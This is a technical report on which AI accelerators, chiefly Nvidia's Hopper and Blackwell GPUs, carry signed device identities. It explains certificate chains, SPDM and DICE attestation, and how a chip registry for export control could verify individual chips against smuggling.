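# Which AI chips in use carry signed device identities, and how much computing power a certificate registry could cover

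## What is a signed device identity, and how does it differ from a serial number?

An AI accelerator is a chip built or mainly used for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs. Makers normally give each chip, or the board that carries it, a serial number. Some makers also give the chip a signed device identity, which is a secret key unique to that chip and a certificate in which an authority, usually the maker, vouches for the matching public key. Both distinguish a chip from others of the same model, but only the signed identity lets an outsider verify which chip it is.

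The difference matters most to people who have to count chips they do not own. United States rules require a licence to export advanced accelerators to China, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a registry that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. If an official using such a registry reads a serial number off a screen in a data centre, the number alone does not show that the chip in the rack is the one registered under it.

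A serial number alone does not prove a device's identity. An owner can find a GPU's serial number on a sticker on the card, in the Windows control panel, through a command-line tool called nvidia-smi, or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer used to manage the server (Nvidia, 2023). Someone can move the sticker to another card, and whoever controls the machine can alter the software to display any number. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, notes in its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) that in many devices the identifier is just a number in flash memory, which a user or an intruder can change or copy.

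American prosecutors say people moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers to prepare for an inspection. According to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which the U.S. Department of Justice published in March 2026, three men diverted servers with restricted chips to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. They allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors, and before a Commerce Department visit, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to remove the stickers and attach them to the replicas. The manufacturer's compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers that August, as EconoTimes reported in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. One defendant has pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro denies the charges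 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

A replica that cannot start up would fail any electronic check, with or without signatures. Signatures defend against a more careful fraud, which would use working servers with a few cheap chips and software that reports the serial numbers of expensive ones.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A signed identity starts from a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key can be shared with anyone. The chip can use the private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to make a new one.

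A toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, fits on a few lines. Multiply 3 by 11 to get 33. Let the public key be the pair (3, 33) and the private key be 7. (The 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 2 × 10, the product of the two primes each less one.) To sign the number 5, the chip raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

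$$5^7 = 78125 \equiv 14 \pmod{33}$$

To check the 14, the verifier cubes it:

$$14^3 = 2744 \equiv 5 \pmod{33}$$

The result is 5 again, which shows that whoever answered knew the 7. Anyone could work out the 7 by factoring 33, but real RSA keys use products hundreds of digits long, which no known method can factor in a practical time on existing computers. Many devices use elliptic curves instead of RSA. The arithmetic is different, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks the signature.

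A verifier can't tell from a public key alone whose it is, so the device also needs a certificate. This usually holds the model name, the serial number and the public key, and the maker signs the whole certificate. The Trusted Computing Group calls it "a cryptographic version of the serial number plate". The maker's signature ties the serial number to the key, so if anyone edits the number, the signature no longer matches.

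The maker's signing key must also be certified, so certificates form chains. Each authority signs the certificate of the one below it, starting from a root certificate, which is typically signed with its own key. No higher authority certifies the root, so the verifier must already have a copy from a source it trusts. This layering lets the maker lock the root key away and use lower-level keys for daily signing in the factory.

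When a key leaks or an authority makes a mistake, the authority can revoke the affected certificates. It publishes a signed list of revoked certificates, which verifiers check before accepting a certificate. Revoking a chip's own certificate excludes only that chip, while revoking an intermediate certificate excludes every chip whose chain passes through it, including uncompromised ones. A verifier that never fetches an updated list will keep accepting a stolen key indefinitely.

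### One check, worked through

The official now brings a laptop with checking software and a copy of the maker's root certificate. The exchange runs roughly as DMTF, another industry standards body, lays it down in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*:

1. The verifier asks the chip for its certificate chain.
2. The verifier makes up a large random number, known as a nonce, and sends it as a challenge.
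3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
4. The verifier checks that signature with the public key in the lowest certificate.
5. The verifier checks the lowest certificate with the public key in the one above, and so on up to the root, which must match the copy on the laptop. It also looks for each certificate on the revocation lists.
6. Only now does the verifier read the serial number in the device certificate and look it up in the registry.

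A fraudster who copies a label from a missing chip onto a cheaper one can also copy the missing chip's certificate, because certificates are public. The fraud still fails at step 3, because signing the challenge requires the missing chip's private key, which the cheaper chip does not hold.

The fraudster might have recorded the real chip's answers before shipping it abroad, but an old answer fails against a new challenge. In the toy numbers, suppose yesterday's challenge was 5 and the recorded answer was 14. Today the verifier sends 8, and the right answer is 2, because 2³ = 8. If the fraudster replays 14, the verifier cubes it, gets 5 instead of 8, and rejects it. Real nonces are long enough that the chance of one repeating is negligible.

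A forged authority is harder to spot. The fraudster generates a new key pair, writes a certificate with whatever serial number the registry expects, and signs it with a homemade root bearing the maker's name. Every signature in this chain is mathematically valid, so a verifier can detect the forgery only by comparing the root with its own authentic copy. This is why it matters whether a maker publishes its root certificate.

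The check shows that the holder of the private key answered, but not that the holder is in the room with the official. A dummy server could pass the challenge over a network to the real chip in another country and pass the answer back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses timing the exchange as a partial remedy. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge comes from at most 150 kilometres away. Connecting the verifier directly to the machine during a physical inspection further reduces the risk of such a relay. The check also fails if someone has extracted the private key from the chip, because a copy of the key produces equally valid signatures.

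### Secure boot, identity and attestation

Product documents tend to mention secure boot, device identity and attestation together, and it is easy to take one for proof of another.

A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries a valid signature from an approved signer, usually the maker. To check the signature, the chip needs the signer's *public* key, or a fingerprint of it, in fuses or read-only memory. Every chip of a model can hold the same key or fingerprint. A chip can therefore have strong secure boot but no private key, in which case it cannot prove which chip it is.

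Device identity requires a private key unique to each chip. It shows which chip answered, but not what the chip is running.

Attestation also covers that. As the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes.) When challenged, the chip signs the nonce together with these hashes, and the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that the maker has signed. The first hash is computed by hardware and unchangeable code that nothing earlier has checked. Engineers call this hardware and code the root of trust, and the rest of the check depends on its being correct.

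The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation is worth little without a reliable identity, because a compromised device could pass off a clean machine's report as its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) asks that accelerators authenticate from a hardware root of trust and that a protected key sign the measurements from secure boot, so that a remote party can check them without trusting the host computer.

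A registry needs certificates that identify each individual device, which many other users of attestation do not need. Some certificates show only that a device is a genuine product of a given maker and model, and conceal which unit it is. That suits laptops and phones, whose owners want privacy, but it would be useless for a registry because one genuine accelerator could be presented in place of a hundred missing ones.

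### SPDM, DICE and confidential computing

SPDM is the standard protocol that devices use to send their certificates and signed measurements. In March 2026 DMTF announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted it as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. SPDM support on a data sheet does not establish that a chip has a device certificate, because the DMTF specification makes the certificate optional. A vendor may instead give the chip's public key alone to a chosen verifier in a trusted setting such as the factory, which leaves no certificate chain for anyone else to check.

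DICE is a standard method of deriving a device's keys from a built-in secret and the firmware it has loaded. At power-on, the root of trust hashes the secret together with a measurement of the first firmware layer:

$$\text{layer secret} = H(\text{device secret},\ H(\text{firmware}))$$

A hardware latch then hides the device secret, and the firmware receives only the result. Each layer repeats the step for the next one and issues a certificate for it. Tampered firmware produces a different layer secret and therefore different keys, so it cannot sign as the clean version would. As with SPDM, knowing that a chip uses DICE is not enough to tell who can check it. The Trusted Computing Group also describes a form of DICE that needs fewer resources because it uses symmetric cryptography, but the verifier then needs access to the same secret as the device. An outsider cannot run that check unless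 the maker shares the secret, which no sensible maker would do.

Confidential computing means processing data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Before a company sends sensitive work to rented servers, it wants proof that they are genuine hardware with the protection switched on. Attestation provides that proof. AI work passes from the main processor to accelerators, so they have to take part too. Newer accelerators use SPDM to set up an encrypted link that ends inside the customer's protected area, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). Customer demand for this proof is probably the main reason that publicly checkable accelerator identities exist, so registries would be reusing a feature that makers built for another purpose.

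The arrangement is strongest when one company makes the chip and another runs the data centre, because defrauding the customer would then require both companies. But cloud firms increasingly design their own accelerators, so the same company may make the chip, sign its certificate and check the result. The customer then mostly has to trust that company.

### Four grades of identity

What a registry can do with a chip depends on where its key is stored, who signed its certificate, whether the root certificate is public, and whether an outsider can verify its identity. This report uses these criteria to sort accelerators into four grades, and later uses the grades to count how much computing power a registry could cover.

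| Grade | Where the key sits | Who signed the certificate | Public root? | Can an outsider run the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly verifiable | In the chip | The maker, through a chain | Yes | Yes, with access to the chip |
| Operator-verified | In the chip, or in security hardware tied to it | The owner or cloud operator, or a maker that serves only them | No | No |
| Vendor-claimed | In the chip, on the maker's account | The maker, on its own account | None found | No tool found |
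| Unsigned | No identity key known | Nobody | None | An outsider can read the label but not test it |

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs are the standard example of the top grade. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces a key fused into the chip through five certificates to an Nvidia root. Public verification still requires a connection to the chip, which the owner can refuse.

When an identity is graded operator-verified, a government inspector or a foreign treaty partner gets only the operator's report of the result. The cryptography may still be strong. A cloud company may run a strict system for its own fleet, with unique keys and fresh challenges at every start-up. The public certificate standard even provides for identities that the owner signs, which the Trusted Computing Group compares to a company's asset tags.

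The lower two grades describe the public evidence about a chip, so a chip in either grade may still hold a unique key. Makers give security documents to large customers under non-disclosure agreements, and they may use a chip's key only for repairs or for decrypting firmware. A maker that has already put unique keys in its chips and kept a reliable record of the public halves could raise chips in use to the top grade by issuing certificates, publishing a root and releasing a tool, provided the firmware lets the key answer a challenge. A software update cannot add a fused key to a chip that left the factory without one.

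## How does an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell chip prove which chip it is?

Nvidia introduced its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, which includes the H100, in 2022 and its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in 2024. It burns a private key into each of these chips at the factory and signs a certificate for that key. An H100 derives a second key from a built-in secret and its firmware, certifies it with the factory key, and uses it to sign answers to a verifier's challenges. The verifier checks an answer by following five certificates up to Nvidia's root.

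Nvidia has published overviews and patents on the mechanism but keeps most of the firmware closed, so the fullest public account is a reconstruction by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source driver, recorded its exchanges with the GPU, and extracted the certificates and signed reports from them. They then compared their findings with Nvidia's patents.

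The researchers used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s of the SXM5 type, which mounts directly on a server board. They attached a single GPU to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. They ran two such virtual machines, one with a driver from Nvidia's 550 series and one with a driver from the 570 series. They observed the certificates and reports they describe, but their account of what happens inside the chip is partly inference.

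### A permanent key and a key that depends on the firmware

Nvidia calls the permanent key the device identity key and writes it into fuses, microscopic links that a manufacturer can set only once. According to the patents, only a small security processor inside the GPU, called SEC2, can read it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same kind of key for Blackwell, a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture and that never reaches software, firmware or the host computer.

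When an H100 starts up, it combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key's public half, and the chip signs its reports with the private half. As in DICE, different firmware leads to different keys.

When an update changes an H100's measured firmware, the chip derives a new attestation key and issues a new certificate for it, but its device identity key stays the same. A registry that had filed the chip under its attestation certificate would then lose track of it, so a registry should file each chip under its device identity certificate instead.

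Some of the firmware comes from the driver, which the machine's owner usually controls. The driver sends the GPU a first piece of code, and a boot processor called the FSP checks Nvidia's signature on it before letting it run. That code then checks the next, larger piece. The owner can therefore load any version Nvidia has signed, including old ones that may have known flaws, but not a homemade one. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, notes that secure boot does not show that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that Nvidia still approves of it. The verifier needs the signed report to find out which version is running.

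The researchers could not watch the chip derive or use its keys. They also could not establish which processor produces the reports, because it is the FSP according to the speakers in a 2023 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference, but SEC2 according to the patents. They argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It doesn't affect a registry either, because the signature is verified the same way.

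It matters much more whether each key really is unique, and here outsiders have to take Nvidia's word. A test on one GPU can show that the chip holds a key Nvidia has certified. It cannot show that no other chip holds the same key, or that Nvidia kept no copy. (A registry would at least notice if two chips presented the same device certificate.)

The study also doesn't show how hard it would be for a well-funded owner to cut a chip open and read out the key. The researchers excluded such attacks, remarking that they are technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The weaknesses they found concern data moving between the processor and the GPU, and none exposes the identity key. For example, the driver encrypts the commands it sends but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable.

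### Five certificates, two from the chip and three from the driver

The chip itself stores or generates only the two certificates that are specific to it. The driver supplies the other three.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The chip's own device identity key | The attestation key belongs to this chip |
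| Device identity | The GPU | Nvidia's provisioner authority | This is one particular genuine Nvidia GPU |
| Provisioner | The driver | Nvidia's model authority | The provisioner authority may certify chips |
| Model | The driver | Nvidia's root | The model authority belongs to Nvidia |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Its own | Nothing, unless the verifier already trusts it |

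A cloud customer has some reason to accept certificates from the driver, because the customer runs it inside its own confidential virtual machine and so has some control over it. An inspector visiting a data centre has no control over the driver, because it belongs to the party under inspection.

The verifier can nevertheless work without trusting the driver, which only delivers the certificates. If an owner alters the driver to hand over a completely forged chain, the verifier replaces the forged root with its own copy of the genuine one, and the forged model certificate fails the check against it. If the owner instead uses Nvidia's genuine upper certificates and forges only the device identity certificate, that certificate fails the check against the genuine provisioner certificate. Only a genuine chain passes, and to use one the owner needs a chip that can sign with the matching key.

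The check therefore depends on the verifier having a genuine copy of Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia distributes with its verification software. An inspector should download that software from Nvidia rather than accept a copy from the chip's owner, who could have replaced the root certificate.

### One full check of an H100

The verifier is usually a program that a cloud customer runs in its virtual machine before giving the GPU any confidential work. The program collects the five certificates, replaces the root certificate with its own copy, and checks the signatures from the device identity certificate upwards.

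The verifier also has to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It does this by querying Nvidia's revocation service, which uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Under OCSP, a verifier sends a query about one certificate and receives a signed answer, instead of downloading a whole list of revoked certificates. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the verifier's output, the result for a chain can be valid, expired, invalid or revoked. The verifier includes a nonce in this query too, so that an owner cannot replay an answer from before a revocation.

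If the chain passes, the verifier generates a nonce and asks the GPU for an attestation report that contains it. The verifier then checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. A valid signature and a matching nonce prove the chip's identity, because Nvidia has certified the device identity key, which has certified the attestation key, which has just signed a fresh message.

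The last step is to check whether the chip is running approved firmware in an approved configuration. An H100's report contains 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, with its size and a code for the kind of measurement. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the card's firmware for starting the GPU.

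The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch the matching reference files, which Nvidia calls reference integrity manifests (RIMs), from another Nvidia service. These files are also signed, with their own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the top certificate itself. It then compares each record in the report with the values the files allow. If any record doesn't match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

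Customers who do not want to run these steps themselves can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which Nvidia offers alongside its revocation and reference services. For the H100 and the B200, Intel (2026) has built a single procedure that checks both the GPU and the confidential virtual machine it is attached to.

Anyone with access to the chip can run this check, but the result depends on Nvidia, which holds the root key, answers the revocation queries and publishes the reference values. Nvidia could certify a key that is not in any real GPU, or revoke the certificate of a genuine one. Its revocation service also receives queries about each chip that somebody verifies, so a government that ran a registry this way would show Nvidia which chips it was inspecting and when. This is probably tolerable for American export enforcement. China would have more reason to object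 if the registry were set up by treaty, since Nvidia is subject to American law.

A registry could depend less on Nvidia by keeping a copy of each chip's device identity certificate. It could then check the chip's later answers against the key in that certificate without contacting Nvidia, though it would miss any revocation Nvidia issued in the meantime.

### How a genuine chip can fail

The verifier checks identity and firmware separately, so a chip can pass the identity check and still fail the overall check. Nvidia describes such a case in an advisory about HBM3, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package on many Hopper GPUs. When Nvidia's diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, Nvidia can set fuses that permanently switch the channel off. The GPU then keeps working normally, and the customer does not have to return it.

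The repair changes the chip's physical configuration, which the chip measures and reports. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU used with one of them fails attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. Nvidia advises upgrading the driver and stresses that the failure is not a security vulnerability. Its list of affected versions includes 550.54.15, which the IBM and Ohio State researchers used in one of their two virtual machines. If their GPU had been repaired this way, it could have failed attestation in the same way despite being genuine.

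The repaired chip fails when the verifier compares the measurements, after it has accepted the certificate chain and the signature on the report. The verifier can attribute the unexpected measurement to this particular chip only because the chip signed the report containing it, so a registry entry for the chip would still be correct.

A chip can also fail attestation because of its operating mode. Nvidia (2025) warns in its August release notes that this will happen to a GPU in "devtools" mode, which is used for debugging. Problems with Nvidia's own services can cause a failure too. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that the reference service had no file for one version of the H200's firmware. Without that file, a verifier has nothing to compare the measurements with, even if the chip is genuine.

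An inspector who treated every failed attestation as a sign of fraud would therefore waste time on repaired chips and missing files. But the measurements still matter, because a chip running old firmware with a known flaw may be open to manipulation, in which case its signatures are less trustworthy. The registry should record two results for each chip, one for the certificate chain and signature and one for the measurements.

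### Does the check work with confidential computing switched off?

Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, a mode that the owner can turn on or off. Owners of large training clusters have good reasons to leave it off. According to the August 2025 release notes, the mode is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that big clusters use to connect their servers. It lets network cards move data directly into and out of GPU memory. Confidential computing also reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload, when Nvidia tested it on a B300 server running the language model Qwen 3.5.

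If a chip could prove its identity only in this mode, a registry could not check most training clusters without interrupting them. Nvidia's documentation differs on this point for Hopper and Blackwell.

Blackwell GPUs can prove their identity without confidential computing, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to Corelib, a software library for collecting evidence from GPUs. The library uses SPDM to retrieve the signed report and the device's certificate chain from the GPU's firmware. Nvidia's *Getting Started* guide lists the requirements as a Blackwell GPU, administrator rights on the machine, and version 1.1.0 or later of Nvidia's attestation software. Nvidia released version 1.1.0 in February 2026.

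To inspect a chip, the official could make up a nonce, which in Nvidia's example is 64 hexadecimal digits, or 256 bits. The owner's administrator would type a single command containing the nonce, and the machine would return a block of text with the nonce, the signed report and the certificates. The official would then check this text on a computer that the owner has never touched. The process doesn't involve a virtual machine, but the owner has to cooperate because only an administrator can run the command.

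Nvidia does not say whether a Hopper chip can return its certificates with confidential computing off. Blackwell is the only architecture on Corelib's list. The older instructions in Nvidia's *Attestation* guide, which cover the H100 and later chips, begin by telling the user to create a confidential virtual machine. In the guide to its newer software, Nvidia distinguishes attestation for confidential computing from "general GPU attestation", and for the general kind it offers a choice between Corelib and NVML, the management library that the nvidia-smi tool also uses. But the only hardware requirement it gives is "a supported NVIDIA GPU", without a list of models. Anyone with an H100 and administrator rights could find out in a few minutes whether NVML returns the certificates or an error when confidential computing is off.

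Even if the answer turns out to be no, the key is still in the chip, and the owner can switch the mode on for an inspection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the GPU keeps this setting in a small memory chip attached to it and applies it at the next reset. Switching is inconvenient because the owner has to stop the work on the GPU, reset it, and start a confidential virtual machine. That requires a recent enough operating system and a main processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypt a virtual machine's memory. The documented procedure does not work on a server without such a processor.

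Checking a whole eight-GPU server this way is possible but clumsy. In the August 2025 release, each confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, though one server could run several such machines. For Hopper, Nvidia also offers Protected PCIe, a variant that assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one virtual machine. It supports only air-cooled servers of Nvidia's standard eight-GPU design.

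### What Nvidia documents for each product

An outsider can use a key in the silicon to check a chip only if Nvidia also supplies certificates, reference values and software that work with the product. If Nvidia supports the check on a product, the chip must hold a key, but a chip with a key may be in a product on which Nvidia does not support the check. The table lists keys and support separately.

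| Product | Evidence that the silicon holds a key | Does Nvidia document a check? | Signed report with confidential computing off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Researchers extracted its certificates and reports | Yes | Nvidia does not say |
| H200 | Follows from the supported check | Yes | Nvidia does not say |
| H800 and H20 | Follows from the supported check | Yes | Nvidia does not say |
| GH200 | Likely, since it contains a Hopper GPU | Not found for this product | Nvidia does not say |
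| B200 | Nvidia describes a fused signing key | Yes | Yes, under general Blackwell support |
| B300 | Nvidia describes a fused signing key | Yes | Yes, under general Blackwell support |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Nvidia describes a fused signing key | Yes | Yes, under general Blackwell support |
| GB200 and GB300 | Likely, since they contain Blackwell GPUs | For Blackwell in general, not by name | Probably |
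| Rubin | Nvidia claims support for confidential computing | Only in general terms | Nvidia does not say |

Support for attestation starts with Hopper. An answer in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes an earlier feature on Ampere, the previous generation, as a proof of concept.

The evidence is best for the H100, because people outside Nvidia have seen its certificates. The H200 had early problems with its reference files, but the August 2025 release notes cover the chip, and it is listed with the H100 in Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* as hardware for running confidential workloads in containers.

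The H800 and the H20 are versions of Hopper that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The release notes give a minimum firmware version for each. A registry can use the same method to identify the chips that Nvidia sold to China legally and the H100s whose export the rules restrict, so an inspector can tell a declared H20 from a smuggled H100 falsely reported as an H20.

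Among the Blackwell products, the release notes describe support for the B200 as generally available, Nvidia's term for a finished feature, not a trial. They also add support for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card that fits into ordinary servers. They don't mention the workstation cards sold under the RTX PRO 6000 name, so they don't establish support for those. Support for the B300 came later, and Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list it as new in version 1.1.0.

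Products that combine a GPU with Grace, Nvidia's Arm-based main processor, are harder to classify. The GH200 joins Grace to a Hopper GPU, while the GB200 and GB300 join it to Blackwell GPUs, usually in racks of 72 GPUs called NVL72. The August 2025 notes mention none of these products. Nvidia's *Support Matrix*, a list of hardware that works with its software, marks the GH200 and the NVL72 racks "bare metal only", which means that the software runs directly on the machine rather than in a virtual one. Nvidia's usual procedure for confidential computing needs a virtual machine, so one might conclude that these products cannot take part.

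Nvidia's current documentation also describes a form of confidential computing for AI labs in which the customer controls the entire host and its software. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, someone asked whether all Grace-Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, lack confidential computing like the GB10, the chip in a small desktop computer. The reply was that this limitation is specific to the GB10.

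For the GB200 and GB300, a registry can largely avoid the question of confidential computing, because Corelib does not need it. Nvidia lists Blackwell as a whole as supported and provides the library for both Arm and x86 processors. The obvious reason for an Arm version is machines like the GB200, which use the Arm-based Grace processor. It is reasonable to count both products as publicly verifiable, though with somewhat less confidence than the B200. One successful Corelib run on an NVL72 rack, with the certificates made public, would remove most of the doubt.

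Corelib's list does not include Hopper, so it does not help the GH200 in the same way. The GH200's GPU very probably holds a key and a certificate like those of the H100, but there is no documented way for an outsider to obtain them, so the GH200 does not yet belong in the top grade.

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it with Hopper and Blackwell as a platform that supports confidential computing, and Nvidia's product pages present several Rubin systems, including a 72-GPU rack and an eight-GPU server. Support for confidential computing implies attestation, and therefore some kind of signed identity. But these are sales descriptions, and they don't show how many Rubin systems customers are already using. Rubin should be graded vendor-claimed until it has been independently tested or Nvidia has published firmware versions and working commands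 for it, as it has for the B200.

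## Which Nvidia chips have no signed identity that an outsider can check?

Nvidia documents no way for an outsider to verify the identity of any GPU older than Hopper. It also documents none for its gaming cards, the Jetson modules it sells for robots and cameras, or its Ada cards, which came out at about the same time as Hopper. Most of these chips show no sign of an identity key, but the A100 probably holds a key and a certificate that its ordinary firmware does not use.

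### Does the A100 hold a key?

The A100, from the 2020 Ampere generation, was Nvidia's main GPU for training AI models before the H100. The best evidence that it has a key comes from Microsoft, which worked with Nvidia on Ampere Protected Memory, an early form of confidential computing on GPUs. Microsoft says Nvidia gives the GPU's root of trust a unique identity at manufacture and creates a certificate for it.

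In its protected mode, the GPU proves its identity much as an H100 does, by signing a report with an attestation key that the permanent device key endorses. The driver checks this report, sets up an encryption key with the GPU over SPDM, and then encrypts all the data it sends.

Microsoft offered Ampere Protected Memory on Azure as a private preview, in virtual machines with up to four 80 GB A100s. The feature kept data secret but could not stop an attacker from tampering with the program running on the GPU. Hopper protects against both data exposure and tampering. Ampere Protected Memory remained a proof of concept, and by November 2024 support for SPDM and attestation was "effectively just Hopper", according to the answer in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*.

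Nvidia's product brief for the 80 GB A100 card seems to contradict Microsoft's account, because its table of security features marks firmware attestation "No" for the GPU chip on its own (Nvidia, 2022). Both accounts can be true if the chip contains the key but the firmware on an ordinary A100 never signs anything with it. This is the most likely explanation, because Ampere Protected Memory relied on new firmware. Neither company says whether every A100 has a certificate, so Nvidia may also have put keys in only some of them.

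Some A100 cards have firmware attestation, but it comes from a separate security controller on the board, the CEC1712, which checks the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start. Any key the controller holds would identify the controller, not the GPU, and the brief gives no root certificate that an outsider could use to check the controller's reports.

Many buyers never got the controller. Nvidia told customers in *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* that the CEC1712 was in severe shortage and that the company would also sell six products without it: the A100 80GB, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2. Two cards with the same model name can therefore differ in whether they have the controller. On the 80 GB A100, the last group of digits in the part number starts with 0 if the card has the controller and with 1 if it does not.

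### The "AMPERE or HOPPER" entry

Nvidia's guide to its verifier's output lists a check that passes if the architecture in the attestation report is "either AMPERE or HOPPER". Nvidia repeats this wording for all three versions of the output format. It could easily lead a reader to conclude that the A100, an Ampere chip, can attest.

The wording probably dates from the preview. It leaves out Blackwell, which Nvidia's tools support, so it can't be an accurate list of what the verifier accepts today. Even if the verifier still accepts Ampere reports, that doesn't show that an ordinary A100 can produce one, because the verifier only checks reports that a GPU has already produced.

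Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which documents its GPU management library, also suggests that the A100, an Ampere chip, might have an identity that an outsider can check. The guide describes functions that fetch a GPU's certificate and attestation report, and gives their scope as "Ampere or newer fully supported devices". But Nvidia doesn't name those devices, and its software can display confidential-computing fields for GPUs that lack the feature. In *Confidential Compute memory attributes are reported as zero on unsupported GPU*, a user found that nvidia-smi showed protected-memory figures of zero for a GTX 960, a gaming card several generations older than the A100. So a function might run on an A100 without an error and still return nothing useful.

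The rest of the evidence suggests that an outsider can't check a signed identity on the A100. Nvidia asks for an H100 or later in its attestation instructions. By default, Nvidia's local verifier compares the driver with a reference file named after GH100, the Hopper chip. Google Cloud's verification software has codes for only two GPU architectures, Hopper and Blackwell. Even if someone got a signed report from an A100, they would have trouble finding a verifier that accepts it.

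Anyone with an A100 and administrator rights could test this by calling the certificate function, checking the chain against Nvidia's root, and then requesting a report containing a fresh nonce.

The A100 belongs in the vendor-claimed grade until someone publishes such a test. Nvidia's partner has described a factory key and certificate, and Nvidia documents functions that might access them, but Nvidia offers no procedure that an inspector could use. For a registry, an A100 is therefore no better today than a chip with no signed identity, though new firmware from Nvidia might change that.

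### Why signed firmware is not enough

Nvidia began protecting GPU firmware before it offered device identities. According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware with AES since the V100, the data-centre GPU of the Volta generation. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the chip checks the firmware with the same secret key that Nvidia used to mark it as genuine.

The V100 therefore contains a secret key, but probably shares it with every other V100. They all need the same key if Nvidia wants to release a single firmware file that every V100 accepts. If an operator swaps two V100s between servers, each chip checks the same file with the same key and starts normally, so nothing in the process tells them apart.

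Nvidia added three more protections over the next two data-centre generations, Turing and Ampere, though it doesn't say which generation introduced each one. It encrypted the firmware, which makes flaws harder to find, and added a way to revoke old firmware versions. It also added defences against fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or clock to try to make it skip a security check.

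All of this helps the chip reject bad software, but Nvidia describes no unique identity key for Volta or Turing. It says the "on-die" root of trust and measured boot, in which the chip records hashes of its firmware, began with Hopper.

Nvidia does not always use the phrase "root of trust" to include device identity. In the A100 product brief, it covers only secure boot, secure firmware updates, protection against rollback to older versions and recovery from damaged firmware.

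Firmware protection still matters for the labels that software reads from these chips, because an operator who could load homemade firmware could make the GPU report a false number. In the brief, Nvidia also marks "key revocation" as unavailable on A100s without the extra controller, which presumably means that these cards cannot be made to reject firmware signed with a leaked key.

### Ada, workstation, gaming and Jetson chips

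For the Ada generation, the evidence consists almost entirely of omissions. Ada's data-centre cards include the L40S and the L4, which Nvidia lists in the support matrix for its business AI software alongside workstation cards such as the RTX 6000 Ada. None of these cards appears in Nvidia's attestation instructions. The "AMPERE or HOPPER" entry also omits Ada, as do Google's architecture codes.

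Ada's absence from Nvidia's lists of chips that support attestation is fairly strong evidence that Ada chips have no signed identity an outsider can check, because the lists cover chips from before, during and after Ada's time. A recent example is the list for Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service, which companies use to track their own data-centre GPUs. Nvidia lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin as the supported architectures and offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. No Ada product supports attestation, so no closely related chip gives reason to think the others contain an unused key. The "Ampere or newer" label in the NVML guide literally includes Ada, but it is weak evidence for the same reasons as with the A100.

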